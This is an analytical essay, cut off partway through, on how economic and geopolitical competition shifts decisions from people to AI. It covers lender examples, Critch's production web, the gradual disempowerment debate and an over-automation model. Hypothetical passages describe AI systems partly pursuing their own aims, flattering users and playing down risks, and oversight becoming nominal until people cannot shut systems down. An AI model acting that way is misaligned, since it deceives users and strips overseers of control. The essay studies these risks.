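# How economic and geopolitical competition shifts decisions from people to AI in firms and governments

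## What it means for competition to shift decisions from people to AI

Firms and governments make many routine decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, what price to charge, which tax return to audit and which radar contact to treat as hostile. Until the late twentieth century, people made nearly all of them. Software has since taken over some, and artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range because current systems can read documents, plan and operate other programs, whereas older software mostly followed rules written by programmers. An organisation that hands such decisions to AI may become faster or cheaper than one that keeps people in charge. If it then gains customers, capital or military advantage, its competitors have to hand over decisions too or fall behind, and they may do so even if their managers think that people decide better.

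Researchers disagree about how strong this pressure is and how much harm it does. The most pessimistic view is the *gradual disempowerment* hypothesis, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden takeover. In a related scenario, the *production web*, automated companies trade mostly with one another until what they produce has little to do with human needs. A more ordinary view is that a bank that approves loans by software has lowered its costs and changed little else.

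Much of the current concern is about *AI agents*, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The usual measure of their ability, proposed by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this had reached about a working week by November 2026. Agents do less well in real work. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that agents working without human intervention finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though staff may also have got better at picking what to delegate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that the task length extrapolated from benchmarks,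 at 80% reliability, is 133 times the one OpenAI sees in practice. Models' judgement also lags. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when the evaluation group METR had models design new tests, its staff found none of the tests useful.

### A lender and its faster rival

Two lenders in the same city might handle the same loan application differently. At Lender A, a loan officer reads the applicant's payslips and answers in two days. Lender B feeds the same data to an AI system and answers in seconds. AU Small Finance Bank made this change and cut its response time from two days to 20 seconds for a quarter of its customers, according to *Loan Origination Automation*, a page by FICO, which sells the software.

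Three things can differ between A and B: who does the work, who decides, and whose interests the outcome serves. Each can change while the others stay the same.

Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026) describes banks where AI refreshes a borrower's credit score, updates the value of the collateral and checks whether the property is up for sale. People at those banks still decide how much money to set aside for bad loans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar split in frontier AI development, where the company's agents write code and run experiments while people set the research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

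A decision can also shift to AI while people's work stays the same. Suppose A's loan officers still interview applicants and check payslips, but A now requires them to follow an AI system's answer. The officers no longer make the lending decision.

Whose interests a decision serves can change even when no decision moves from a person to AI. Suppose lender B's system approves loans without human involvement on both Monday and Tuesday, but overnight B's owners change its target from loans that borrowers repay on time to loans that earn the most in late fees. The change benefits shareholders at borrowers' expense. Human decisions don't always favour borrowers either. The loan officers at lender A also worked for its shareholders, and B's system might well approve sound applicants whom a hurried or prejudiced officer would refuse. An AI system's decisions may also fail to serve anyone's intended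 aim. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the target that a designer sets for an AI system to an incomplete contract, because no set of instructions covers every case and so the designer can't be sure what the trained system is optimising.

### Delegation, influence and oversight

*Delegation* means letting an AI system make a decision that a person used to make, with or without later review. Some lenders already delegate on a large scale. The chief executive of OppFi, an American online lender, reported an automatic approval rate of 79% in one fourth quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Earnings Show AI Lending Platforms Scaling Originations*.

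*Influence* is the ability of people to change what a firm, market or government actually does, which is different from having formal authority over it. A lender's board may have full legal power to switch off an AI system but little influence if the lender no longer employs anyone who can assess a loan. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two hypothetical examples in which people keep their formal authority but lose influence. In one, a corporate board tries to go against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better business strategy. In the other, officials don't understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully.

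*Human oversight* means that a person checks an AI system's decisions and can overturn them. It becomes *nominal oversight* when it officially exists but rarely changes a decision. Suppose B hires one officer to review the system's refusals, and she receives 400 in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If she overturns two a week, her oversight looks nominal, but the system may have made only two mistakes. An auditor could test her oversight better by adding known mistakes to her pile and counting how many she catches.

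The volume of work that AI produces can be enough to weaken human checks on it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Waiting for people also slows the work down. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions to agents waiting for human input, so a firm in a hurry could save time by having its agents wait for people less often.

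Whether a person *should* make the final decision depends partly on errors. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Zhong in which several decision-makers handle a yes-or-no case one after another, and each may correct an existing mistake or introduce a new one. The best order depends on each decision-maker's chance of correcting a mistake divided by its chance of introducing one, and whoever has the highest ratio should go last. If the loan officer corrects 30% of the bad decisions that reach her and introduces errors into 5% of the good ones, her ratio is 6. A second AI system that corrects 40% and introduces errors into 4% has a ratio of 10, so it should go after her. Hadfield and Koh think the final decision-maker is likely to be a person at the current state of the technology, but they don't consider this inevitable, and they leave open how much efficiency a firm gives up by insisting on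 it. They also ask what should count as an error, since a refusal that does B no harm may still leave the applicant without a house.

### How pressure reaches the slower lender

*Competitive pressure* is the loss of customers, capital, security or position that an organisation suffers, or expects to suffer, if rivals automate and it does not. For Lender A, this pressure can come from its customers, its investors or its managers' fears.

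The most familiar route is through customers. Borrowers who want an answer today go to B. FICO argues that slow lenders lose prime, low-risk borrowers in particular. If so, A's trouble compounds, because the applicants still in its queue are the ones faster lenders didn't want. Some figures fit this account. OppFi's chief executive said that automatic approval had helped raise its lending by 48% in a year. According to Bonadio's *Practical Applications of AI in Financial Institutions Part 1*, VyStar Credit Union can approve over 60% of loans instantly with AI, against about 30% with conventional digital lending. But all of these numbers come from companies that sell or use the software, and none of them measures how many of the new borrowers would otherwise have gone to a slower lender.

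Fear can push firms to adopt AI before they have lost any customers. In 80,000 Hours' account, the first adopters do well, which encourages their competitors to adopt AI too. Managers may have more personal reasons. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that boards are pressing chief executives to get value from their AI spending. A recruiter told Peck that some companies are replacing 20 to 30% of their leadership team because those executives "can't make the jump into AI". Peck also cites the economist Torsten Slok, who finds no financial payoff from AI so far for large American companies outside the technology sector. So executives are apparently losing their jobs over a technology that hasn't yet paid off, which lost sales can't easily explain. Fear also holds firms back. Banks worry about paying for an AI agent's mistakes, and a consultant told Peck that firms that see a liability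 risk are stopping.

Investors can also put pressure on a lender, because it depends on outside funding. If they come to believe that B will take the market, A's share price falls and its borrowing costs rise, perhaps while its customers are still content. This route has the weakest support of the three. The plummeting share price in 80,000 Hours' profile is hypothetical, and if Slok is right about the missing payoff, investors have had little reason so far to punish firms outside the technology sector for holding back.

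### When both lenders end up worse off

Some invented numbers can help explain why the two lenders might both automate and both regret it. Suppose that A and B split 100 good borrowers a month evenly and earn one unit of profit (say $1,000) on each. If both use loan officers, each lender earns 50 units a month. If only one automates, 30 of the other's borrowers move to it for the quick answer. Automating also costs a lender a net 10 units a month, which is the software fees plus the losses on bad loans that an officer would have caught, minus the wages it saves.

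| | B keeps its loan officers | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its loan officers** | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 20, B earns 70 |
| **A automates** | A earns 70, B earns 20 | A earns 40, B earns 40 |

If B keeps its officers, A earns 70 by automating and 50 by holding back. If B automates, A earns 40 by automating and 20 by holding back. Automating is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both automate and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had kept their officers. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two suspects who each get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore inform, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Here the outcome is *over-automation*, meaning more automation than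 the competing firms would choose if they decided jointly.

The trap comes from an *externality*, a harm or benefit of a choice that falls on others and that the chooser therefore ignores. When A automates, it counts the 30 borrowers it gains and ignores that B loses them. Other externalities fall on people who aren't in the table, such as an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses and who can't find anyone to appeal to.

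Whether the lenders face a dilemma depends quite a lot on the particular numbers. Let *s* be the number of borrowers who switch and *c* the net cost of automating. Whatever B does, A gains *s* − *c* by automating, and if both automate, each ends up worse off by *c*. So the dilemma exists only when *c* is greater than zero and smaller than *s*. If borrowers hardly care about speed and only 5 of them would switch, then *s* is 5 and *c* is 10, so neither lender automates. If AI saves money on balance, so that *c* is −10, both lenders automate and each earns 60. Neither lender would object to that outcome, though their borrowers and former staff might.

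The table also simplifies in two ways. It assumes that A gains 20 from automating regardless of what B does, but Hadfield and Koh point out that an AI agent's value to one buyer can depend on which agents other buyers have, since some agents may work better with copies of themselves and others may do better against particular rivals. It also assumes that the lenders can't make binding promises. If they could, both would want to commit to keeping their loan officers.

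### Two motives that need no rival

A lender with no competitors might still automate, most obviously to cut costs. This is the case of a negative *c*, in which a monopolist would want to save the 10 a month as much as any other lender. People at the 58 companies in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but reduced hiring, as one would expect from firms that want to save on wages, with or without competitors. But *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that Adobe, Salesforce and two other early adopters found that agents pay off only in fewer, more targeted uses and with redesigned workflows.

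The other reason is that managers may want tighter control, and a manager who values it enough might automate loan decisions even at a loss. An AI system applies the lending policy the same way at every branch, without favouring relatives, and records each decision. AI also lets managers monitor the remaining staff more closely. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu and based on the same Anthropic interviews, describes managers who use AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to question employees on the spot about a drop in efficiency. *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) concludes from those interviews that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

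These explanations can in principle be tested against each other because they make different predictions. If rivals drive automation, it should come fastest where borrowers can easily switch lenders, and it should tend to follow a competitor's launch. If cost or control drives it, a monopoly or a benefits office, which has no customers to lose, should automate about as readily as a lender with ten competitors. In practice the motives mix, since A may be cutting costs because B has cut its interest rates. It still matters whether A would have automated if B had kept its loan officers, because that affects what might stop A from automating. A binding agreement between the two lenders would remove A's fear of losing borrowers to B, but A would still have the same wage bill and so the same reason to cut it.

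## The argument that automated firms and states stop needing people

If cost and competition keep favoring automation, the two lenders may automate their management as well as their loan decisions. They may also buy from suppliers that have done the same, and end up lending mostly to other automated companies. Some researchers argue that a whole economy could change in this way until it no longer served people, and that governments could too. They make the case in words rather than equations, and it rests mostly on the claim that firms and governments serve people largely because they need them.

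### An economy with no people at the end of it

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described the end point in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother who buys one of the cars wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an optimisation algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each replacement raises profits. Later an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the company starts making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company did this, the economy would still grow and build mines, roads and factories, but nobody would get anything they wanted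 from it. Alexander calls this an *ascended economy*.

Alexander raised an objection himself. The first companies sold things to people, later ones sold things to those companies, and so on, so every chain of sales should lead back to a human customer and every chain of shares to a human owner. An exception would be a closed loop in which one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses the robots to mine steel, and the two trade forever without a human customer. But no investor has a reason to fund such a loop, so he thought it could arise only by accident.

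He also worried about long chains, in which each firm serves the next one slightly imperfectly. If each link lost 1% of the purpose that reached it, only 37% of the original would be left after a hundred links. In one real example, he wasn't sure whose needs were served by a proposal for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, from which traders could exploit the tiny delay before prices in one market reach the other.

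Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent AI would emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. He also wrote little in his essay about how an ordinary economy would lead to this future.

### How a production web could form

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described one way this could happen. His scenario starts with technology companies selling management software that analyses a firm's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software direct the staff. Firms that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives.

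The automated firms can negotiate faster than the rest, so they trade more and more with one another. Firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities partner with robotic manufacturers until the group can make almost anything without buying from outsiders. Critch calls this group the *production web*. One of its members then develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all human staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

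Regulators lose track of the web partly because its firms move too fast for banks run by people. The firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Antitrust policy is based mainly on harm to consumers, which nobody can easily prove in court because the web's goods are cheap and plentiful. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. By the time people are sure the firms' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the web for basic needs and can't shut it down. Production then uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

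Critch retells the story with the roles changed, and every version ends in extinction. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the web, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the web's firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

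Critch concludes that the outcome barely depends on which firm or AI system takes which step, and he calls such a process *robust* and *agent-agnostic*. He gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because any firm that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. He tells a similar story about two countries with automated systems for military retaliation. If he is right, persuading one firm to keep its managers or making one AI system safe would achieve little. He wants safer systems too, but he thinks people also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

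Critch wrote all three stories, so their shared ending is weak evidence that the ending is robust. A commenter on the post questioned its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. This matches the case in the two-lender example where few borrowers switch to the faster lender and neither lender automates. Critch himself mentions research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards and that its effects vary by industry.

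### Whether a loyal firm would still serve its owners

The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano made a more basic objection in the comments on Critch's post. An AI system is *aligned* with someone if it does what that person wants. Christiano pointed out that a firm whose AI systems were aligned with its shareholders could automate, trade and grow as fast as any other firm, and then pay the proceeds to the shareholders. If food and oxygen were running short, its systems would work as hard to secure them as they did to secure electricity for the factories. If the firm was heading for a disaster, its automated chief executive would tell the board. Both commenters thought that the scenario depends on AI systems not doing what their owners want, and that this ordinary failure, rather than competition, causes most of the harm.

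Critch replied that the automated chief executive *is* doing what its board wants. The board has told it to move faster because rival boards have done the same, and the two no longer talk often enough to discuss that instruction. Every board wishes that all of them would slow down, but a board that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. He also argued that alignment comes in degrees and that small flaws accumulate, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He expected firms that want only more resources to outgrow firms that also spend money on human ends.

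Christiano thought that this last effect was real but tiny. In his example, most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on things she cares about. He estimated that her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (Ordinary compounding gives a smaller loss of about a third.) She would still be thousands of times richer than when she started.

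I think this is a strong reply to the extinction ending, but it doesn't solve the lenders' problem. An AI system perfectly loyal to Lender A's owners would still automate, because automating gains A borrowers whatever B does. Another commenter noted that actions that raise a company's share price can also hurt its shareholders, for example when the company pollutes the town where they live or ruins a competitor they have also invested in. And a firm's loyalty to its shareholders doesn't help people who own no shares.

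### Why institutions serve people without shares

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea of gradual disempowerment and stated it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The 80,000 Hours profile describes the idea for a general audience. Kulveit and colleagues first ask why economies and governments serve ordinary people at all. They think it is partly because people take deliberate action, such as voting, striking and boycotting, but more because economies and governments depend on people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

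Firms need workers, and the wages they pay give workers money to spend, so firms make what workers want to buy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators depend on police officers, who can refuse to obey.

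Pensioners are a possible counterexample to this premise. Most do no paid work, and they don't serve in the army, yet many governments spend heavily on them, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and states still need those workers. No democracy has yet had a majority of voters who were economically unnecessary.

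Kulveit and colleagues' closest real-world comparison is the *rentier state*, which gets its money mainly from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Its rulers can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might likewise have little reason to listen to its citizens.

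The argument uses rentier states as an illustration without testing the comparison, which could overstate or understate the danger. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it kept taxing its citizens and remained a democracy. Countries that already have elections and independent courts when AI revenue arrives may therefore do better than countries that built their governments on oil. However, oil replaces only taxpayers, so an oil state still has to recruit people to run its offices and police its streets, whereas a state with capable enough AI might not.

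### Whether AI removes the need for people, and how soon

Earlier machines also replaced workers, but most of those workers found other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it can take over the new tasks as well as the old ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate and why. AI systems can increasingly do both. If AI eventually does nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, the workers it replaces will have no other work to move into.

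The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower and more familiar transition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it and spreading those products through society. They argue that where mistakes are costly or dangerous, the spread lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. In his slides, Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and useful products. The gap that Naam found between benchmark results and OpenAI's own experience fits this account.

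Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to want control for commercial reasons, since a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, think companies with strict human oversight will probably lose to companies without it. The banks that hold back from AI agents for fear of liability fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, at least for now. But the commercial case for human control lasts only while human checkers save more than they cost. A profit-seeking lender might drop the loan officer's review once her salary exceeded the losses she prevented.

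*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The disempowerment argument was always about gradual change, so a delay of several decades wouldn't refute it. The delay would help a great deal in practice, because it would give voters and legislators time to see what was happening. But Mowshowitz warns in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" may mean only a handful of years.

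More evidence may not settle this disagreement quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast their view with the expectation of superintelligence and say that opposing worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to those who hold them.

### What rewards firms and states for removing people

Kulveit and colleagues list four incentives for firms. One is competitive pressure, in the sense already familiar from the two lenders. The others are less obvious:

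- *Scalability.* A lender needs years to train a good loan officer and can't copy her. It can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and the copies work all night. Investors therefore favour firms that can grow this way.
- *Governance gaps.* Employers have to pay minimum wages and social contributions and meet safety standards for their staff. Few comparable rules or charges apply to AI systems.
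- *Anticipatory disinvestment.* A bank that expects to automate underwriting in five years has little reason to train underwriters today, and students have little reason to study for the job. The bank then runs short of underwriters and needs the software even sooner.

According to this argument, states have three reasons to replace people with AI. The first is geopolitical competition, since a country that relies on people for defence, planning or regulation may lose ground to one that relies on AI. The second is efficiency, since software can process cases day and night and apply a new rule almost at once. The third is that AI gives rulers more control, since human officials take bribes, build up their own power and sometimes refuse orders for reasons of conscience.

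Only two of these seven incentives depend on having a rival, although Kulveit and colleagues often write as if competition drove the whole process. A dictator with no foreign enemies, for example, would still want police who never refuse orders. This wish for control is especially troubling because Kulveit and colleagues think that officials' ability to refuse helps keep governments responsive to their citizens.

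In his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that the incentives are strong enough to make firms and states harm people badly. He asks for concrete cases in which a firm or state would gain a lot from doing so, such as by ceasing to grow food, and finds the pressure weak in the examples he can think of. He also argues that few people would need to cooperate, because a few dozen run the leading countries and AI companies. If AI is aligned, it could truthfully warn them that they were about to lose control. He expects them to reach an agreement fairly easily, though this is much disputed.

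Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence, but he expects power to pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. He sees little reason why that group should then lose it to AI systems that do what it wants. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everybody loses influence even though alignment is solved, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes his notes as rough and does not explain how he reached the figure of ten.

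Davidson then tries to build the best case for the other side, and finds it more convincing than he expected. His scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models, and several rival blocs of countries. AI systems that partly pursue their own aims are more competitive. People who use them get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, for instance that nobody can say whether an AI system's projects are worthless. Most customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks. People who worry use AI less, so they lose ground. The human share of control shrinks even though no AI system is trying to seize power. This scenario depends on moderate misalignment, which Davidson suspects may not last, since people would have millions of AI systems helping them correct it.

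Mowshowitz is less reassured by alignment. He divides the problem into phases. In the first, people have to align AI and prevent its catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they face a second phase, in which competition between people who each have obedient AI systems can produce an outcome none of them wanted.

### Whether owning capital would be enough

Davidson thinks people could still live on what they own if wages disappear, and that this answers the economic half of the argument. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. He also sees no reason why competition should lead AI systems to own property, since an owner who lets her AI invest without oversight can stay competitive and still keep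 the returns.

Most people own little, however. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that today's inequality would freeze. If everyone had an equally good AI investment adviser, every fortune would grow at the same rate, and nobody could work their way up because AI would do all the work. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, discusses why the gap might widen instead. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. The economist Thomas Piketty documented that between 1980 and 2010, larger American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones.

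The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that even the rich would keep their position. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats became a minor force within 100 to 200 years, in many countries without violence, even though they had controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which the new factories and railways needed in enormous amounts.

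Millidge gives several reasons. The valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and it could change again, from today's companies to computing power and AI systems. Diversifying helps less than it seems to, because index funds hold established companies while much of the growth goes to new ones. Landlords knew what fields yielded, so they could charge a farmer nearly everything a field produced beyond his subsistence. They didn't know this about factories, so the industrialists kept much of the gain.

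Even small losses of this kind add up. If the original owners lost 1% of their share in each economic generation, they would have half their original share after 69 generations. If they lost half each time, they would have about 0.1% of it after ten. Millidge thinks that newcomers probably take more than half of the new value in practice, and that fast growth shortens the generations.

Commenters on Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived as nobles, and leaves out the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. Another commenter argued that the comparison with aristocrats fails if AI is aligned. Aristocrats would have kept their share, the commenter said, if they had owned some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of industrialists and workers had been wholly devoted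 to enriching them.

The parallel is also incomplete because the industrialists who displaced the landowners were people who could own factories, while AI systems currently can't own anything. The value that today's owners fail to capture would therefore go to other people, such as the founders of new companies. That is closer to the concentration of power Davidson describes than to the disempowerment of everyone. But Millidge also argues that owners could lose control even if AI systems own nothing. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do and rarely control it in detail. If the managers are AI systems that think faster than the shareholders and work in industries the shareholders don't understand, the shareholders may be entitled to the profits but have little say in decisions.

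In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using ownership to keep such companies under control. The law would recognise companies that AI systems run and identifiable people own, and an owner who disliked what a company was doing could take out its assets as dividends and close it. They answer the objection that this would speed up gradual disempowerment by arguing that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, quite possibly to a few AI developers. They add that governments could tax the new companies and share out the money, and that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let a company grow only if it had a record of behaving well.

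Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that redistribution moves the problem without solving it, because people who live on government payments depend on the government just as it stops depending on them. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant. Rich companies could also use their money to change laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They think culture offers less protection than it used to, because harmful ideas tended to die out with the communities they ruined, and AI systems could keep such ideas going. Arbel and colleagues rely on voters to control the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues expect voters to lose power as the economy changes. Which of them is right probably depends on whether governments set up the taxes and limits while they still need their citizens'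 work.

### Losing a share and losing a livelihood

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off or get richer, but they make a shrinking share of the economy's decisions. Millidge expects roughly this, and notes that a minor rich person with a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did a few centuries ago. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, or firms might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

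Davidson replies that a gradual process leaves time to react. People would understand the problem much better once it had begun, they would have powerful AI to help them, and if everyone was losing everything, they would all want to stop it. This is a good reason to doubt that people would slide smoothly from comfort into starvation. But the relative loss would come first, and it might not feel like a loss because incomes would be rising. By the time people were short of food or energy, they might no longer be able to strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders effectively.

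He also questions whether relative disempowerment is bad. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI system might make decisions that serve them better than their own, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues would still count relative disempowerment as a loss, because people who can no longer direct the economy can't correct it if it stops serving them.

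To find out whether any of this is happening, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would be useful, but they wouldn't show which side is right, because Davidson also expects wages to disappear and owners to let AI systems invest unsupervised. It would be more telling to measure how often owners, boards or ministers succeed when they try to overrule an AI system.

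## Economic models of over-automation and of the cost of human checks

Critch, Kulveit and Davidson argue in words, so it is hard to tell how strong the pressure on firms has to be before it harms anyone. Economists have put parts of the argument into equations. Some model whether rival firms lay off more workers than is good even for the firms. Others model whether a firm can afford to keep people checking an AI system that is nearly always right.

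### Why seven firms automate more than they want to

A firm's workers are also other firms' customers. When a shop replaces a cashier with AI, it keeps the whole saving on her wage, but she then spends less at every shop in town, and most of those shops belong to someone else. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a model on this observation. In it, *N* identical firms sell the same product. Each starts with one worker per task and chooses what share of its tasks to hand to AI. Besides *N*, the choice depends on three quantities:

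- *s* is the saving on each automated task, meaning the wage minus the cost of the AI. (For the two lenders, *s* stood for borrowers who switch.) If the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.3, *s* is 0.7.
- *ℓ* is the spending that the whole sector loses for each automated task. Suppose a laid-off worker replaces 30% of her pay through a new job or benefits, and so loses 0.7. If she would have spent half of that on the sector's product, *ℓ* is 0.35.
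- *k* measures integration friction. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task is harder to hand over than the last. Automating a share *α* of the tasks costs *kα*²/2 for every task the firm has, and *k* is 1 in this example.

The values are illustrative and don't describe any real industry.

If one of seven firms automates slightly more, it saves *s* on the extra task and pays *kα* in extra friction. The sector loses *ℓ* in sales, but the seven firms share its revenue equally, so the firm loses only *ℓ*/7, or 0.05. It keeps automating until the extra friction equals the saving minus its own lost sales, which happens at *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* = 0.65, or 65% of its tasks.

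If the seven firms chose a common rate together, they would count all of *ℓ*, because every lost sale would hurt one of them. They would set it at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, which is 35%.

When all firms automate at the same rate, each one's profit per task changes by (*s* − *ℓ*)*α* − *kα*²/2 compared with no automation. The gain is about 0.061 at a rate of 35% and about 0.016 at 65%, so competition eliminates almost three quarters of what the firms could have gained from AI. Workers' total income also falls, to 76% of its old level at the 35% rate and to 55% at the 65% rate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore call over-automation a pure waste rather than a transfer from workers to owners.

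More rivals widen the gap because each firm then bears a smaller share of the sales lost to its own automation. A monopolist bears the whole loss and automates 35% of its tasks. The rate rises to 52.5% with two firms and 65% with seven, and it approaches 70% as the number of firms grows. In this model, a fragmented industry does more damage than a dominant company, although people usually expect competition to discipline firms. The paper suggests looking for the effect in customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing staff with AI agents at the same time.

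Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also suggest watching for profits that fall while firms lay off large numbers of people. In ordinary models, a technology that cuts costs should raise profits. But in the seven-firm example, profits end up slightly higher than before AI, so this warning sign would be missing even though the firms are in the trap. Profits fall below their old level only under harsher assumptions. If laid-off workers replaced none of their pay and had spent all of it in the sector, *ℓ* would be 1, and with no friction every firm would automate everything and lose 0.3 per task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement so far is too small and slow to produce the sign. American employers cited AI in roughly 55,000 of the more than a million job cuts they announced in 2025.

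### Why a pact unravels and a tax does not

The model gives the firms perfect foresight, but each still automates 65% because that is its dominant strategy. If all seven promise to stop at 35%, a firm that secretly goes to 65% raises its own gain from 0.061 to 0.106 and lowers each of the others' gains by 0.015. If the other six break the promise, the one that keeps it ends up 0.029 below where it was before AI, and it would do better to break it too. The two lenders faced the same prisoner's dilemma, except that here the harm comes through customers' wages.

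A firm can also leave the pact openly. The remaining six would then agree on 40%, since they no longer care about the seventh firm's sales. The firm that left would earn 0.091, more than it earned inside, while each member would earn 0.048. By this arithmetic, firms would keep gaining by leaving until only three remain in the pact. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms can't easily see how much of a rival's work AI does, and that punishment can't make a firm that has already rebuilt itself around AI change back. A merger of all seven would work, but it would create a monopoly.

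They then compare six policies by whether each one changes the firm's choice about the next task. Their formulas give the following results for the seven-firm example:

| Policy | Gap between the actual rate and the joint best rate |
|---|---|
| None | 30 percentage points |
| Universal basic income of any size | 30 |
| Tax on profits at any rate below 100% | 30 |
| Workers receive all profits | 26 |
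| Retraining that raises replaced pay from 30% to 65% | 15 |
| Pact among six of the seven firms | 5 for members, 30 for the seventh |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 0 |

A universal basic income goes to everyone, employed or not, so it adds the same amount to spending whether or not a firm lays anyone off. It raises profits and makes workers more secure, but it doesn't change a firm's reward for automating one more task. It could even widen the gap, because higher profits attract new firms. A benefit paid only to laid-off workers would change that reward, because it would reduce *ℓ*.

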